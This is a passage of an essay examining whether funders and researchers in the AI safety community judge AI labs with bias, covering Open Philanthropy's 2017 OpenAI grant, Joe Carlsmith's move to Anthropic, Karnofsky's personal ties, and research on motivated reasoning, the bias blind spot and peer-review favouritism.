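Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, later defended the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum no longer shows his name on the comments, but a mirror of the site still does. He thought critics were assuming that the grant had helped OpenAI start, and he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at effectively zero. After looking back at some of the messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and would have raised its next round and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. He thought its first funders might instead have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI development and was sceptical that it had sped it up.

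Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would have started without the grant, since it was more than a year old when the grant arrived. But this answers the weakest version of the complaint. Others on the forum pointed out that people who worry about the grant usually imagine OpenAI with less money or worse terms from investors, and asked whether it would then have moved more slowly.

One objection was about runway, the time an organisation can operate before its money runs out. The objector asked whether, without the $30 million, OpenAI would have had enough to show by 2019, when Microsoft invested a billion dollars in it. He compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. On these illustrative figures, 30 draws give about a 26% chance of at least one success. The extra draws add less if OpenAI could already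 afford many. If it already had $100 million, another $30 million would raise its chance from about 63% to 73%. If it had $300 million, the increase would be from about 95% to 96%.

The reply was that success was never all or nothing. If OpenAI had run out of money early, it would have needed about $30 million to keep going until it had a better model, not a billion dollars at once, and it could have accepted whatever valuation investors offered. In principle, it could also have gone back to its original funders, who had together pledged up to a billion dollars.

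The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, but it was a much larger share of what OpenAI actually spent. According to figures that a later critic cited, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts its total spending at about $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was nearly a third of that. By 2019, OpenAI was finding it hard to raise enough money as a charity. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told the journalist Kelsey Piper that it had "reached the limits of our fundraising ability as a pure nonprofit".

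This supports Moskovitz's view that OpenAI would have turned to investors earlier without the grant, but it is not clear whether the grant slowed OpenAI down or sped it up. If OpenAI had become a business a year earlier, it might have started racing sooner, in which case the grant delayed that. Or it might have had less impressive models to show investors and raised less money, in which case the grant helped it grow. Moskovitz's doubt that the grant added speed is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to suspect that it did.

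Moskovitz recalled that Altman offered the board seat as a friendly invitation, not to close a deal, and would not have minded a refusal. If so, OpenAI hardly needed the money, which eases the worry that the grant sped up its work. But Hoffman's argument started from the same point. The less OpenAI needed the money, the more likely it is that it valued the approval of a funder whom safety researchers trusted. Moskovitz would presumably answer that young organisations commonly give large funders a seat and like to be on good terms with them. That is true of start-ups, and it may fully explain the offer. Still, OpenAI wanted to hire people who worried about AI, and good terms with the main funder of AI safety work would have helped.

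One researcher who thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made agreed that its effect on recruitment mattered more than the money. He guessed that effective altruists working at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years. He did not think the grant had led most of them to work there, and he thought their presence was probably good on balance because of their influence and safety work. Someone who accepted his estimate of the speed-up but doubted their influence would judge the grant much more harshly.

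### Karnofsky's view and the dispute of 2024

Karnofsky discussed the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released in 2023. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and called the question highly debatable. He thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript that circulated among effective altruists garbles his overall verdict on the grant, so it is unclear whether he ranked it among Open Philanthropy's better grants or only denied that it was among the worse ones.

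In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, had once worked at Open Philanthropy. A few months later the board had no members with close ties to the AI safety community, and any influence the grant had bought at the top of OpenAI was gone.

The argument became much angrier in 2024, on a forum where many AI safety researchers write. A critic argued that OpenAI was clearly putting progress ahead of safety and that anyone should have expected this in 2017, because organisations rarely turn down great wealth and power. He concluded that nobody who had helped recommend the grant should have any further say in decisions about AI safety. He added that objective third parties might need to re-evaluate every major decision those people had taken part in.

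The first reply was that the critic had ignored the stated case for the grant, which was to gain influence over OpenAI, not to speed it up. He answered that the influence had achieved little, since the board could not remove Altman, and that the connection had led people to take jobs at OpenAI. He also thought that $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety group, for most of a decade. His opponents said that to justify excluding the people responsible, he had to show that the grant was an obvious mistake when they made it, and that his points fell well short of this. The board's failure was not inevitable, since people betting on prediction markets had thought for a while that Altman might stay out. One defender thought that the attempt to influence OpenAI had probably done more harm than good but had looked like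 an excellent idea in advance.

A grant can be reasonable when it is made and still turn out badly, and much of the quarrel came from people confusing whether this one was reasonable with how it turned out. The critic had good arguments that the grant went badly, but much less evidence that a sensible funder would have refused it in 2017. Hoffman's essays are some evidence for the second claim, because he raised the problem of endorsement at the time, but one dissenter is not enough to show that the mistake was obvious.

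The critic soon dropped the demand for objective third parties. Somebody had asked who these people were and suggested looking instead for people who had predicted the problem. The critic agreed that this was the better standard, but people who criticized early also have a stake in the verdict.

Another commenter thought the approach was scapegoating and would defeat its own purpose, because a useful inquiry needs the help of those who were there, and they will not help if they expect punishment. He recommended the blameless reviews that Google's engineers hold after a system fails, a practice that began in medicine and aviation. Reviewers assume that the people involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, and look for what misled them. The reply was that blameless reviews work inside an organisation, where somebody in charge can order one and act on the findings, but nobody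 is in charge of the field's largest funder.

Research on escalation of commitment gives some support to both sides. *Vicarious entrapment* explains escalation as an attempt to protect one's self-image after bad news. If that is right, threatening people with disgrace should make them defend their decisions harder, which favours the blameless approach. It also cites several studies in which people escalated less when they were not personally responsible, which favours giving the re-evaluation to somebody else. None of this requires removing anyone from the field. The people who made the grant could share everything they know with reviewers who had no part in it.

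Another worry was that if funders lose influence whenever a visible, risky grant fails, they will make fewer such grants, and nobody will notice the good ones they never made. Several people therefore preferred to judge leaders by how they had treated disagreement. A funder who said in 2017 that the decision was close, and listened to those who opposed it, would deserve more patience than one who dismissed them.

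### Whether the record looks like escalation

If Open Philanthropy had been escalating its commitment, we would expect it to have given OpenAI more money as doubts grew. It had planned to review the grant in depth after three years and consider renewing it, but it does not appear to have made a second grant of this kind. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because by 2020 OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a billion dollars from Microsoft, so a charity had little reason to keep funding it. Escalation is also a response to bad news, and in 2020 OpenAI did not look like a failure to most of its supporters.

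The board seat is a somewhat better test, because it still had value when the money no longer mattered. Someone influenced by sunk costs would have tried to keep it. Karnofsky gave it up, mainly because his wife had helped to found Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy seems to have kept no formal right to name a successor. Some of those who defended the original decision in 2024 thought the real mistake was giving up the seat too easily, which is the opposite of the mistake that sunk costs would have caused.

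Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic in 2021 is harder to classify. It looks more like a change of course than escalation if the original course was to support OpenAI, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in distrust. But if the course was to support a lab run by people who worry about AI, he was putting more into the same strategy after its first attempt had run into trouble. Both descriptions are fair. Even under the second, he may have acted on what the first attempt had taught him, that a single board seat gives less control than founders who share one's concerns. The investment can't test a sunk cost explanation that fits both descriptions.

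People who escalate should also defend their original decision, and the record does fit this, since Moskovitz and Karnofsky both defended the grant or at least declined to condemn it. But they would have done the same if the grant had been a good one, so their defence is weak evidence of escalation. A better test is whether people with the same knowledge and general views, but no responsibility for the grant, judged it more harshly, which is the comparison Staw made with his students. The forum arguments allow only a rough version of that comparison. Some people who had no part in the decision praised the grant warmly and others thought it a disaster, and many on both sides had friends, jobs or funding tied to organisations close to the dispute.

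In 2017 Open Philanthropy emphasized what its partnership with OpenAI would achieve, but Moskovitz later defended the grant mostly by saying that the money had done no harm. Someone who could no longer show the promised benefit might well retreat to this position, though Moskovitz was answering people who had asked about harm. As for benefits, he said that Karnofsky had pressed the rest of OpenAI's leadership to spend time on safety and governance. He added that he was not sure what he could share for legal reasons, and that it is hard to prove what difference any one director makes. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff reportedly said that Karnofsky's board seat had led to good changes that she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement.

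These may be honest accounts of real successes, but we would expect to hear the same accounts if there had been few successes, and outsiders cannot tell which is the case. The minutes of OpenAI's board meetings, or an account of what Karnofsky proposed and what OpenAI then did, would help far more than further psychological research, though even a complete record would leave the effect on speed uncertain.

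Moskovitz's attempt to check his own view is a small example of the problem. He conscientiously reread old messages and talked to Karnofsky. But the messages dated from when both men were persuading themselves that the grant was a good idea, and Karnofsky had more reason than anyone to think his years on the board had been worthwhile. Moskovitz's conclusion may be right, but he would probably have reached much the same one this way even if it were wrong.

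Talk of "sunk costs" also tends to confuse the money spent with the decision to spend it. The wish not to waste money can explain very little about how Moskovitz or Karnofsky sees the grant today. Open Philanthropy spent the $30 million long ago, and nobody now has to decide whether to spend more to rescue it. The sum was never very painful for someone as rich as Moskovitz, and in the theatre experiment the effect of the ticket price had faded before the end of one season.

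The decision itself does not fade in the same way, because whether the grant was wise still affects whether people should trust Karnofsky's judgment about other labs or follow Open Philanthropy's career recommendations. It is rational for others to care about this, whereas it is never rational to care about a ticket one has already paid for. It also gives the people who made the decision a lasting reason to want a favourable verdict. The relevant experiments are those on responsibility, which other researchers have had the most trouble repeating.

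## Identity and the wish to have been right

Most people in the AI safety community never approved a grant to OpenAI or bought shares in Anthropic, so they have no such decision to defend. Many would still be unhappy to learn that backing the labs did more harm than good, because it would reflect badly on their group or on themselves. This can lead to what psychologists call "identity-protective cognition", in which people weigh evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group or their self-image.

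*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) argues that it can make sense for an individual to reason toward the view his group holds. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, so he loses almost nothing by being wrong. But if the people he depends on all hold one view, he could lose their trust and perhaps his job by taking the other. A junior safety researcher is in much the same position, since her opinion of Anthropic will not change what Anthropic does but may matter a lot to her colleagues. The argument fits a large funder less well, because his mistakes could be disastrous by his own standards.

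Kahan and colleagues also think the conditions for this bias are rare. Americans do not split along party lines over whether antibiotics work, because nobody treats the answer as a sign of group membership. A person's view on whether Anthropic is net positive may have become such a sign as prominent people broke with the company, since listeners can now sometimes guess the person's allegiances from it.

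Loyalty differs from the influence of identity because a loyal person knows why she is defending her group. An Anthropic employee is being loyal if she thinks a product launch was reckless but defends it at a party to avoid criticizing her colleagues. If identity had affected her judgment, she would believe the launch was fine.

Shared values can also produce agreement without any bias. Two researchers who think human extinction would be far worse than a decade without new medicines will probably agree on a lot of AI policy, even if they have never met. But they can't work out from their values whether Anthropic made its competitors move faster. If people who share values also agree on factual questions like that one, identity may be the reason, though they may also have read the same things.

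### The responsible lab and the careful reasoner

One identity at stake is belonging to the group that built "the responsible lab", which is much larger than Anthropic's staff. Suppose a university organiser encouraged three students to apply there in 2021. She has no money in the company, but if it made a catastrophe more likely, then she helped a little, and so did many of the people she most admires. The phrase "responsible lab" also encourages people to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, and someone who keeps doing so may never ask the harder and more important question of whether Anthropic should exist. Anthropic could be more careful than every competitor and still have made the world more dangerous by joining the race.

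The other identity is being an unusually careful reasoner. People in the community admire those who change their minds, which should make mistakes easier to admit. This probably works better for small mistakes than for large ones. A researcher who says his forecast was off by two years looks like someone who tracks his accuracy. But if he concludes that he spent ten years helping to cause the disaster he meant to prevent, he has to wonder whether he was ever a careful reasoner.

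Critics of the community could go further and argue that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves. If that were true, the charge against the labs' backers would be much stronger, since many of them are very good with numbers and arguments. The best-known evidence for it is a 2013 experiment by Kahan and colleagues.

### Whether clever people are more biased

Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an imaginary study and asked what the results showed. Some people read about a cream for skin rashes, and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The table was hard to read correctly. As an invented example, suppose that 200 people who used the cream got better and 70 got worse, while 100 people who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because only 74% of those who used it improved, compared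 with 83% of those who did not. But someone who compared the 200 only with the 70, or only with the 100, would think the cream worked. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59% of people got it wrong.

They had also measured people's numeracy, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, and politics made no difference. On the gun ban problem, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was about 25 percentage points among less numerate people and about 45 among highly numerate people.

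Kahan and colleagues had predicted this. They expected people to stop at the shortcut's answer if they liked it and to look harder if they didn't, though only the numerate ones could work out what was wrong. However, the estimate was not very precise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16.

Other researchers have mostly failed to find that the gap widens with numeracy. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent success, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results before their own study. They class *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed. Three of Persson's team judged it more harshly a year later in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, writing that a recent preregistered replication had failed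 to find evidence for the pattern.

Defenders of the original result had some reason to doubt the failed replications. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) questioned whether an early one was a convincing replication. Kahan and his co-authors argued that small samples of easily recruited people could not test a claim about ordinary Americans.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, and one of the original authors agreed beforehand that the panel was good enough. They tested gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, and the gap was still about 8 points after the researchers adjusted for people's existing beliefs about the topic. But numeracy helped people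 just as much when the answer went against their side. On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned the other way, with a gap of 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance.

A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, also found motivated reasoning. More numerate people judged two fictitious studies more evenly, but the evidence on whether numeracy reduced bias towards their own side was inconclusive.

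The research therefore still supports the claim that people read evidence in their own side's favour, though the effect is modest, but not the claim that clever people do it more. Numerate people in the largest study were about as partisan as everyone else, so critics have no good reason to use the backers' intelligence against them, and the backers cannot rely on it either. The table also had a correct answer that anyone could reach with enough effort. No such calculation can show what the world would be like without Anthropic, so effort and skill may help less in judging that.

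### The bias blind spot

In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several biases to people and asked how prone they and the average person were to each. People generally rated themselves as less prone than average, a tendency known as the bias blind spot, and those who did better on measures of thinking ability showed it slightly more. But the size of someone's blind spot had little to do with how biased they were when tested, so people who felt unusually free of bias were mostly wrong.

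West and colleagues claimed only that greater cognitive ability does not shrink the bias blind spot. A New Yorker article turned this into the claim that smart people are more biased. A commenter in the forum thread *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that West and colleagues had said twice that more able people are less prone to most biases.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the blind spot again among 1,057 Americans and Canadians, for all 18 biases they asked about. For one of these, escalation of commitment, people rated their own tendency at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the average person's at 4.80. More able people again had slightly larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.20, so ability accounted for about 4% of the variation. Another team had found no such link in 2015.

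Some of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask about it. Someone who has just read that people in general show a bias has reason to think the average person shows it, but has learned nothing about himself. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the others they tested. Some people are also right to think they are less biased than average. In the second experiment, more able people were less prone to three of the six biases tested, including the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, which had confused much of the argument over the grant to OpenAI. They were no less prone to self-serving bias, which is closer to what critics suspect in the labs' backers.

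The weaker claim, that ability does not remove the blind spot, still looks right. A thoughtful backer who says he has searched himself for bias and found little may well be telling the truth, but his report should hardly change anyone's estimate of how biased he is.

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He published his reasons, and most of the objections a critic would raise, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Both identities were at stake for him, since he was joining the responsible lab and was well known for careful reasoning.

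His "first-pass view" was that Anthropic does more good than harm, averaged over the ways things might go. A frontier lab can do useful work that outsiders cannot, such as studying the most capable models for signs of danger and publishing the results, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do it. He judged that this outweighed the company's part in speeding up the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He added that he was less sure of his conclusion than he would like, and that this exercise could mislead because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

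In the same essay, Carlsmith put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. He described the best available plan as getting lucky, or having less capable AI systems solve the problem in time. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of these companies to go ahead.

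These views are consistent. Suppose no airline flying a certain route is safe enough to operate, but several will keep flying whatever anyone says. A mechanic could reasonably want the regulator to ground them all, think passengers are better off because the most careful airline exists, and take a job with it. His case would fail if that airline's good reputation persuaded more people to fly, or if he could have helped get the route closed. The arguments about Anthropic depend on similar points.

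Carlsmith also worried that the job would change his mind for bad reasons. A company can be an echo chamber, and he described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they absorb the views around them. He had published many of his main views before joining and planned to keep talking to people who saw things differently. But he would not rule out learning things that brought his views closer to those of his new colleagues. If he came to think working there was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

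One reader replied that Carlsmith's essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, even though Carlsmith had concluded the opposite. The reader thought his answers were much weaker than the objections, and accused him of straining to justify a job that he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. Another reader, who said he had no personal stake, answered that Carlsmith probably just disagreed about how strong the objections and answers were. The critic then said that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, working against the labs, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty.

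The critic was partly unfair. Carlsmith did discuss efforts to restrain AI development and the argument that people should pursue them from outside the labs. He replied that restraint only buys time, so somebody must also learn how to make AI safe. He added that a lab can support restraint too, for example by sharing evidence of danger. The critic also accused Carlsmith, with the phrase "deep down", of something closer to deliberate spin than to motivated reasoning.

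On the forum, 16 readers marked that they disagreed with the critic's comment and 3 that they agreed. This is weak evidence against him, because many of them presumably had friends at Anthropic or had placed hopes in it. Readers also disagreed with Carlsmith's essay, by 6 to 3, but as somebody pointed out, a person can think Carlsmith was wrong without thinking that he was rationalising.

### Telling rationalisation from candid weighing

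The concessions in such an essay don't show that its writer had an open mind, because a careful person who had already decided to join Anthropic and wanted to feel that he had been fair would also list the objections to joining. Expressing gloom about AI didn't really go against Carlsmith's own interest either, since his old colleagues and Anthropic's leaders also worried about extinction.

The essay contains criticism that his new colleagues would dislike, which is better evidence. He thought it was bad that Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that the company had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction, and that he wished he were more confident it would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

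It also matters whether Carlsmith judged evidence for and against Anthropic by the same standard. Some early investors seem to have believed that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Carlsmith said that breaking such a commitment would be bad, but that being sincerely reluctant and later giving way was different, and he thought Anthropic's reluctance had been sincere. Critics also complained that Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. He had not looked into this in detail and thought the changes might well have been reasonable, though he took them as a reason not to rely on voluntary rules.

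Each of these judgments is defensible, and each gives Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. A useful check, like the one that worked in the death-penalty experiment, is to ask whether Carlsmith would have been as generous if the same facts had been about OpenAI. He passed one version of this test, because he also defended safety researchers at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, though he knew the people he was defending.

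Carlsmith wrote that he might be right to work at Anthropic even if the company were net negative, since one person can do good inside a harmful organisation. This is true, but it means that no evidence about Anthropic's overall effect would have settled his decision. A lot of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and he chose not to explain his thinking about that. He may have had excellent reasons, but the essay leaves out much of what readers would need to judge them.

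Some parts of his readiness to leave are easier to test than others. He said that if he couldn't write publicly as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to go, and outsiders can at least see whether he keeps writing. He named no comparable sign that Anthropic had become harmful, and one reader asked him what conditions would make it right for the company to drop out of the race. He also expected that if he left, it would most likely be for better work rather than over the ethics of the job.

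Carlsmith published so much before he joined Anthropic that readers may learn more from comparing his later writing with his earlier work than from the essay. If his estimate of the danger falls sharply and he cites nothing that outsiders can examine, the most likely explanation will be that he absorbed the new estimate from his colleagues. If he gives new arguments, readers can assess those. The comparison will be imperfect, since he may learn real things at Anthropic that he cannot share, and seven years at Open Philanthropy were not a neutral starting point. For now, the essay is good evidence that a well-informed person can coherently hold all these views, but only weak evidence that Anthropic is net positive.

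### People whose identity is opposition

Opponents of the labs also have identities to protect. A campaigner whose friends regard a job at Anthropic as a betrayal would lose standing if she concluded that the company had done some good. If she is known for refusing to make excuses for the labs, she would also have to see herself differently. The experiments on partisan reasoning give no reason to think she is immune, and the bias blind spot suggests she will notice rationalisation in Carlsmith sooner than in herself.

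Carlsmith's critic does not do very well on the same tests. He treated the concessions in the essay as a sign that Carlsmith knew he was wrong. But if Carlsmith had left them out, a critic could have accused him of ignoring the danger, so the concessions don't support the accusation.

People can make the same mistake with the labs' test results, interpreting them so that their opinion of a lab stays the same whether or not it reports a problem. When Anthropic reports that one of its models behaved badly in a test, an opponent can call the report marketing, and when it reports nothing, she can call that secrecy. A supporter can just as easily call the report honest and the silence prudent.

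Opponents may also demand proof that Anthropic made other labs more careful while taking it as obvious that it made them faster. Both claims are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened without Anthropic. Opponents can reasonably treat them differently on the grounds that the labs are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, and so should have to prove their case. But that is a value judgment about who should bear the burden of proof, not evidence that the harm was larger than the benefit.

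In a related discussion, mostly about Carlsmith's equity, one commenter recalled the argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something may distort judgment more than owning shares does. He thought this applied to AI pessimists too, but that it was fair to hold people to a stricter standard when their company's product might destroy the world. That is a good reason to demand more care from people at the labs, but it does not make their opponents' judgments more accurate.

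## Friendship, marriage and shared households

Many of the people who judge the labs have friends, former housemates or relatives who work there. *Conflicts of interest in healthcare* (McCartney, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) counts social and personal interests as conflicts alongside financial ones, and adds that people with conflicts often have knowledge needed for a good decision.

A personal tie can improve someone's judgment of a lab, bias it, and discourage them from voicing it, all at once. Suppose a funder is deciding whether to support a lab where her closest friend works. She has heard over dinner for years how the lab makes decisions, so she knows more about it than other funders do. She also likes her friend, so she tends to think well of the place he chose to work. If she comes to think the lab is reckless, she may keep quiet to avoid hurting him, and an outsider trying to learn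 what well-informed people think of the lab would then never hear her worst doubts.

### Evidence from peer review

Scientists often have to judge work by people they know or people whose research resembles their own. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) studied nearly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

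Good scientists get cited more, so comparing related and unrelated applicants would confuse favouritism with merit. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but are otherwise very similar as scientists.

Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised her chance of funding by 3.1%. Most of this was bias, which helped her about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality, measured by the citations the research later received. But these reviewers also knew more about the applicant's work. Li found that funding decisions followed quality over 50% more closely when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area, so a weak application could do worse when a reviewer understood it.

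Li estimated that ignoring these connections would have changed about 2,500 of 93,558 decisions, and that the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes, slightly more cautiously, that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

The NIH bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application. The reviewers in Li's study knew the applicants' research but were mostly not their friends, so her results are about shared interests more than affection.

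Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, came closer to studying friendship. They examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, those who had written a paper with one of its authors scored it 0.42 points higher on a 1-to-4 scale than those at least three steps away in the co-author network. After adjusting for reviewers' prominence, each step closer was associated with a score about 0.11 points higher. Reviewers' estimated chance of recommending rejection was 7.1% in the closest group and 20.4% in the most distant.

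Reviewers who had never written with the authors but shared a co-author with them were also somewhat kinder than more distant reviewers, though they had little to gain from doing anyone a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues think this is because scientists in the same circles belong to the same "schools of thought" and share assumptions about what good work looks like. The researchers could not tell whether close reviewers were too kind or distant ones too harsh. Closeness explained less than 1% of the variation among reviewers of the same paper.

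A funder has to predict what an organisation will do, which is harder than checking a finished paper. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe several studies of such predictions, which also found favouritism. In a Swedish fellowship competition, for example, applicants from a reviewer's own institution got an extra 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and a study of a later round found a bonus of 15%.

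If the AI safety community is like neuroscience, its members will judge the labs where their friends work somewhat too kindly, and will do the same to a lesser degree for the labs where friends of friends work. Some of that kindness will come from having learned to think about AI from the same people, so it would remain if the friendships ended.

### The ties behind the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties at the end of the page announcing its grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's advisors Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

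The disclosure was clear, but readers had to work out for themselves how the ties might have affected the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the most important labs largely on the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. They were well placed to know, and they were right about OpenAI's importance, but researchers can be expected to say that their own lab matters. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations, which should have helped offset this bias.

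Open Philanthropy counted its staff's informal relationships with people at OpenAI as an advantage, because they would make it easier for the two organisations to talk. This is reasonable for a grant meant to buy influence, since researchers are more likely to tell a friend than a stranger that something is going wrong. But a director who lives with some of the staff may find it harder to object to what the company does. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page about the grant before Open Philanthropy published it. That is a good way to catch factual errors, but it makes the page unlikely to include doubts about OpenAI's leaders.

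The judgment that OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values has probably held up worst. Friendship doesn't fully explain it, because Karnofsky's closest known ties were to two researchers, not to Altman. Amodei apparently came to distrust OpenAI's leaders later, and in 2017 he may not have seen enough to distrust them.

Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI became closer while he was on its board. He had joined the board to oversee safety and governance, and by the time his wife, Daniela Amodei, left the company, she was its vice-president of safety and policy. A director would normally stay out of decisions about his wife's work, but doing so would have kept Karnofsky out of much of the oversight he was there to provide.

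### Karnofsky's later disclosures and moves

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and stayed at Open Philanthropy until 2024, when he moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about this, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He remained on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

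One reader said that the conflict of interest was more alarming if Karnofsky was now going to influence national policy. Karnofsky replied that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of a company, whatever she did with her shares, and that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He added that the new job gave him no authority over grants, and that people would have to decide for themselves how much to discount his arguments.

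Karnofsky also pointed out that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's shares, if it affected them at all. He deserves some credit for taking a position against his family's financial interest. But he risked little by saying what he would do if it were up to him. Supporting a specific proposal that Anthropic opposed would be stronger evidence of independence.

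On another occasion, he objected to people inferring from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on a particular issue. He said such inferences had been wrong more than once, but did not deny that the conflict of interest might affect his views. Both points are fair, because marriage makes it more likely that two people agree but is a poor guide to what either thinks about any one question.

His ties could also push him in opposite directions. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he declined to call OpenAI a negative force, even though his wife and brother-in-law had left it and were competing with it. Loyalty to them would have favoured harsher criticism, but he also had his own grant to defend. Readers cannot tell how much either mattered to him.

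Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where he worked on the 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This made his position easier to understand, since people don't expect an employee to judge his employer neutrally.

These relationships predate most of the money. In a reply to Karnofsky's announcement, Moskovitz said he was grateful to Daniela Amodei for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna. When Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, he was backing a company co-founded by someone who had helped introduce him to his main adviser on giving. His friendships could have influenced his opinion of the company, even though he was free to invest his own money as he liked. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it a big stretch to call the investment a conflict of interest because it did not go through Open Philanthropy, which is right as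 far as Open Philanthropy's duties go.

### Open Philanthropy's disclosure policy

The disclosure about OpenAI was among the last that Open Philanthropy made under its old practice. Until August 2017, it published relevant relationships in its grant write-ups. Since then, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it has generally disclosed them only internally. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, leaving a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant.

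Open Philanthropy said that its thinking about what to share had changed, and that some disclosures had intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. There is no evidence that the OpenAI grant prompted the change, though the timing, only five months after the grant, may look suspicious. The privacy concern is also reasonable, because a junior employee should not have to disclose publicly whom she is dating for a charity to receive a grant.

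Under the new policy, the person investigating a grant must tell the decision-makers about any relationship that might matter, and they consider it before approving the grant. The decision-makers may be as well informed as before, but the public knows less. If Open Philanthropy made a grant like the one to OpenAI under this policy, outsiders might never learn that the people involved shared a house. Open Philanthropy could protect individuals' privacy and still publish aggregate figures, such as how many grants each year involved a close personal tie and how those grants turned out compared with the rest.

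Open Philanthropy also explains in the policy that it does not ban such grants because many of its investigators have strong connections in their fields, and it believes a ban would "force us to pass over some of our best chances at impact".

Li's findings give this argument some support, since the NIH would have funded slightly worse research if its committees had ignored the reviewers who knew most about it. But this benefit came from reviewers who knew an applicant's work, after the NIH had excluded those with the closest ties. It doesn't follow that Open Philanthropy would benefit from keeping an applicant's housemate involved in the decision.

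A biased reviewer can also do less damage at the NIH. About 30 people attend each committee meeting and vote anonymously, so one person's enthusiasm has little effect unless others share it. At a foundation, a single investigator may write most of the case for a grant. The NIH also makes thousands of grants whose results researchers can count, which is impossible for the catastrophes that a grant to OpenAI prevented or made more likely.

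Favouring connected people can also do harm that Li's comparison would miss. In *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she told the American Economic Association that outsiders may decide not to enter a field that looks like a club. Her data cover only submitted applications, so they leave out good ones that nobody wrote. Similarly, a researcher with no friends at Open Philanthropy might not apply for its funding.

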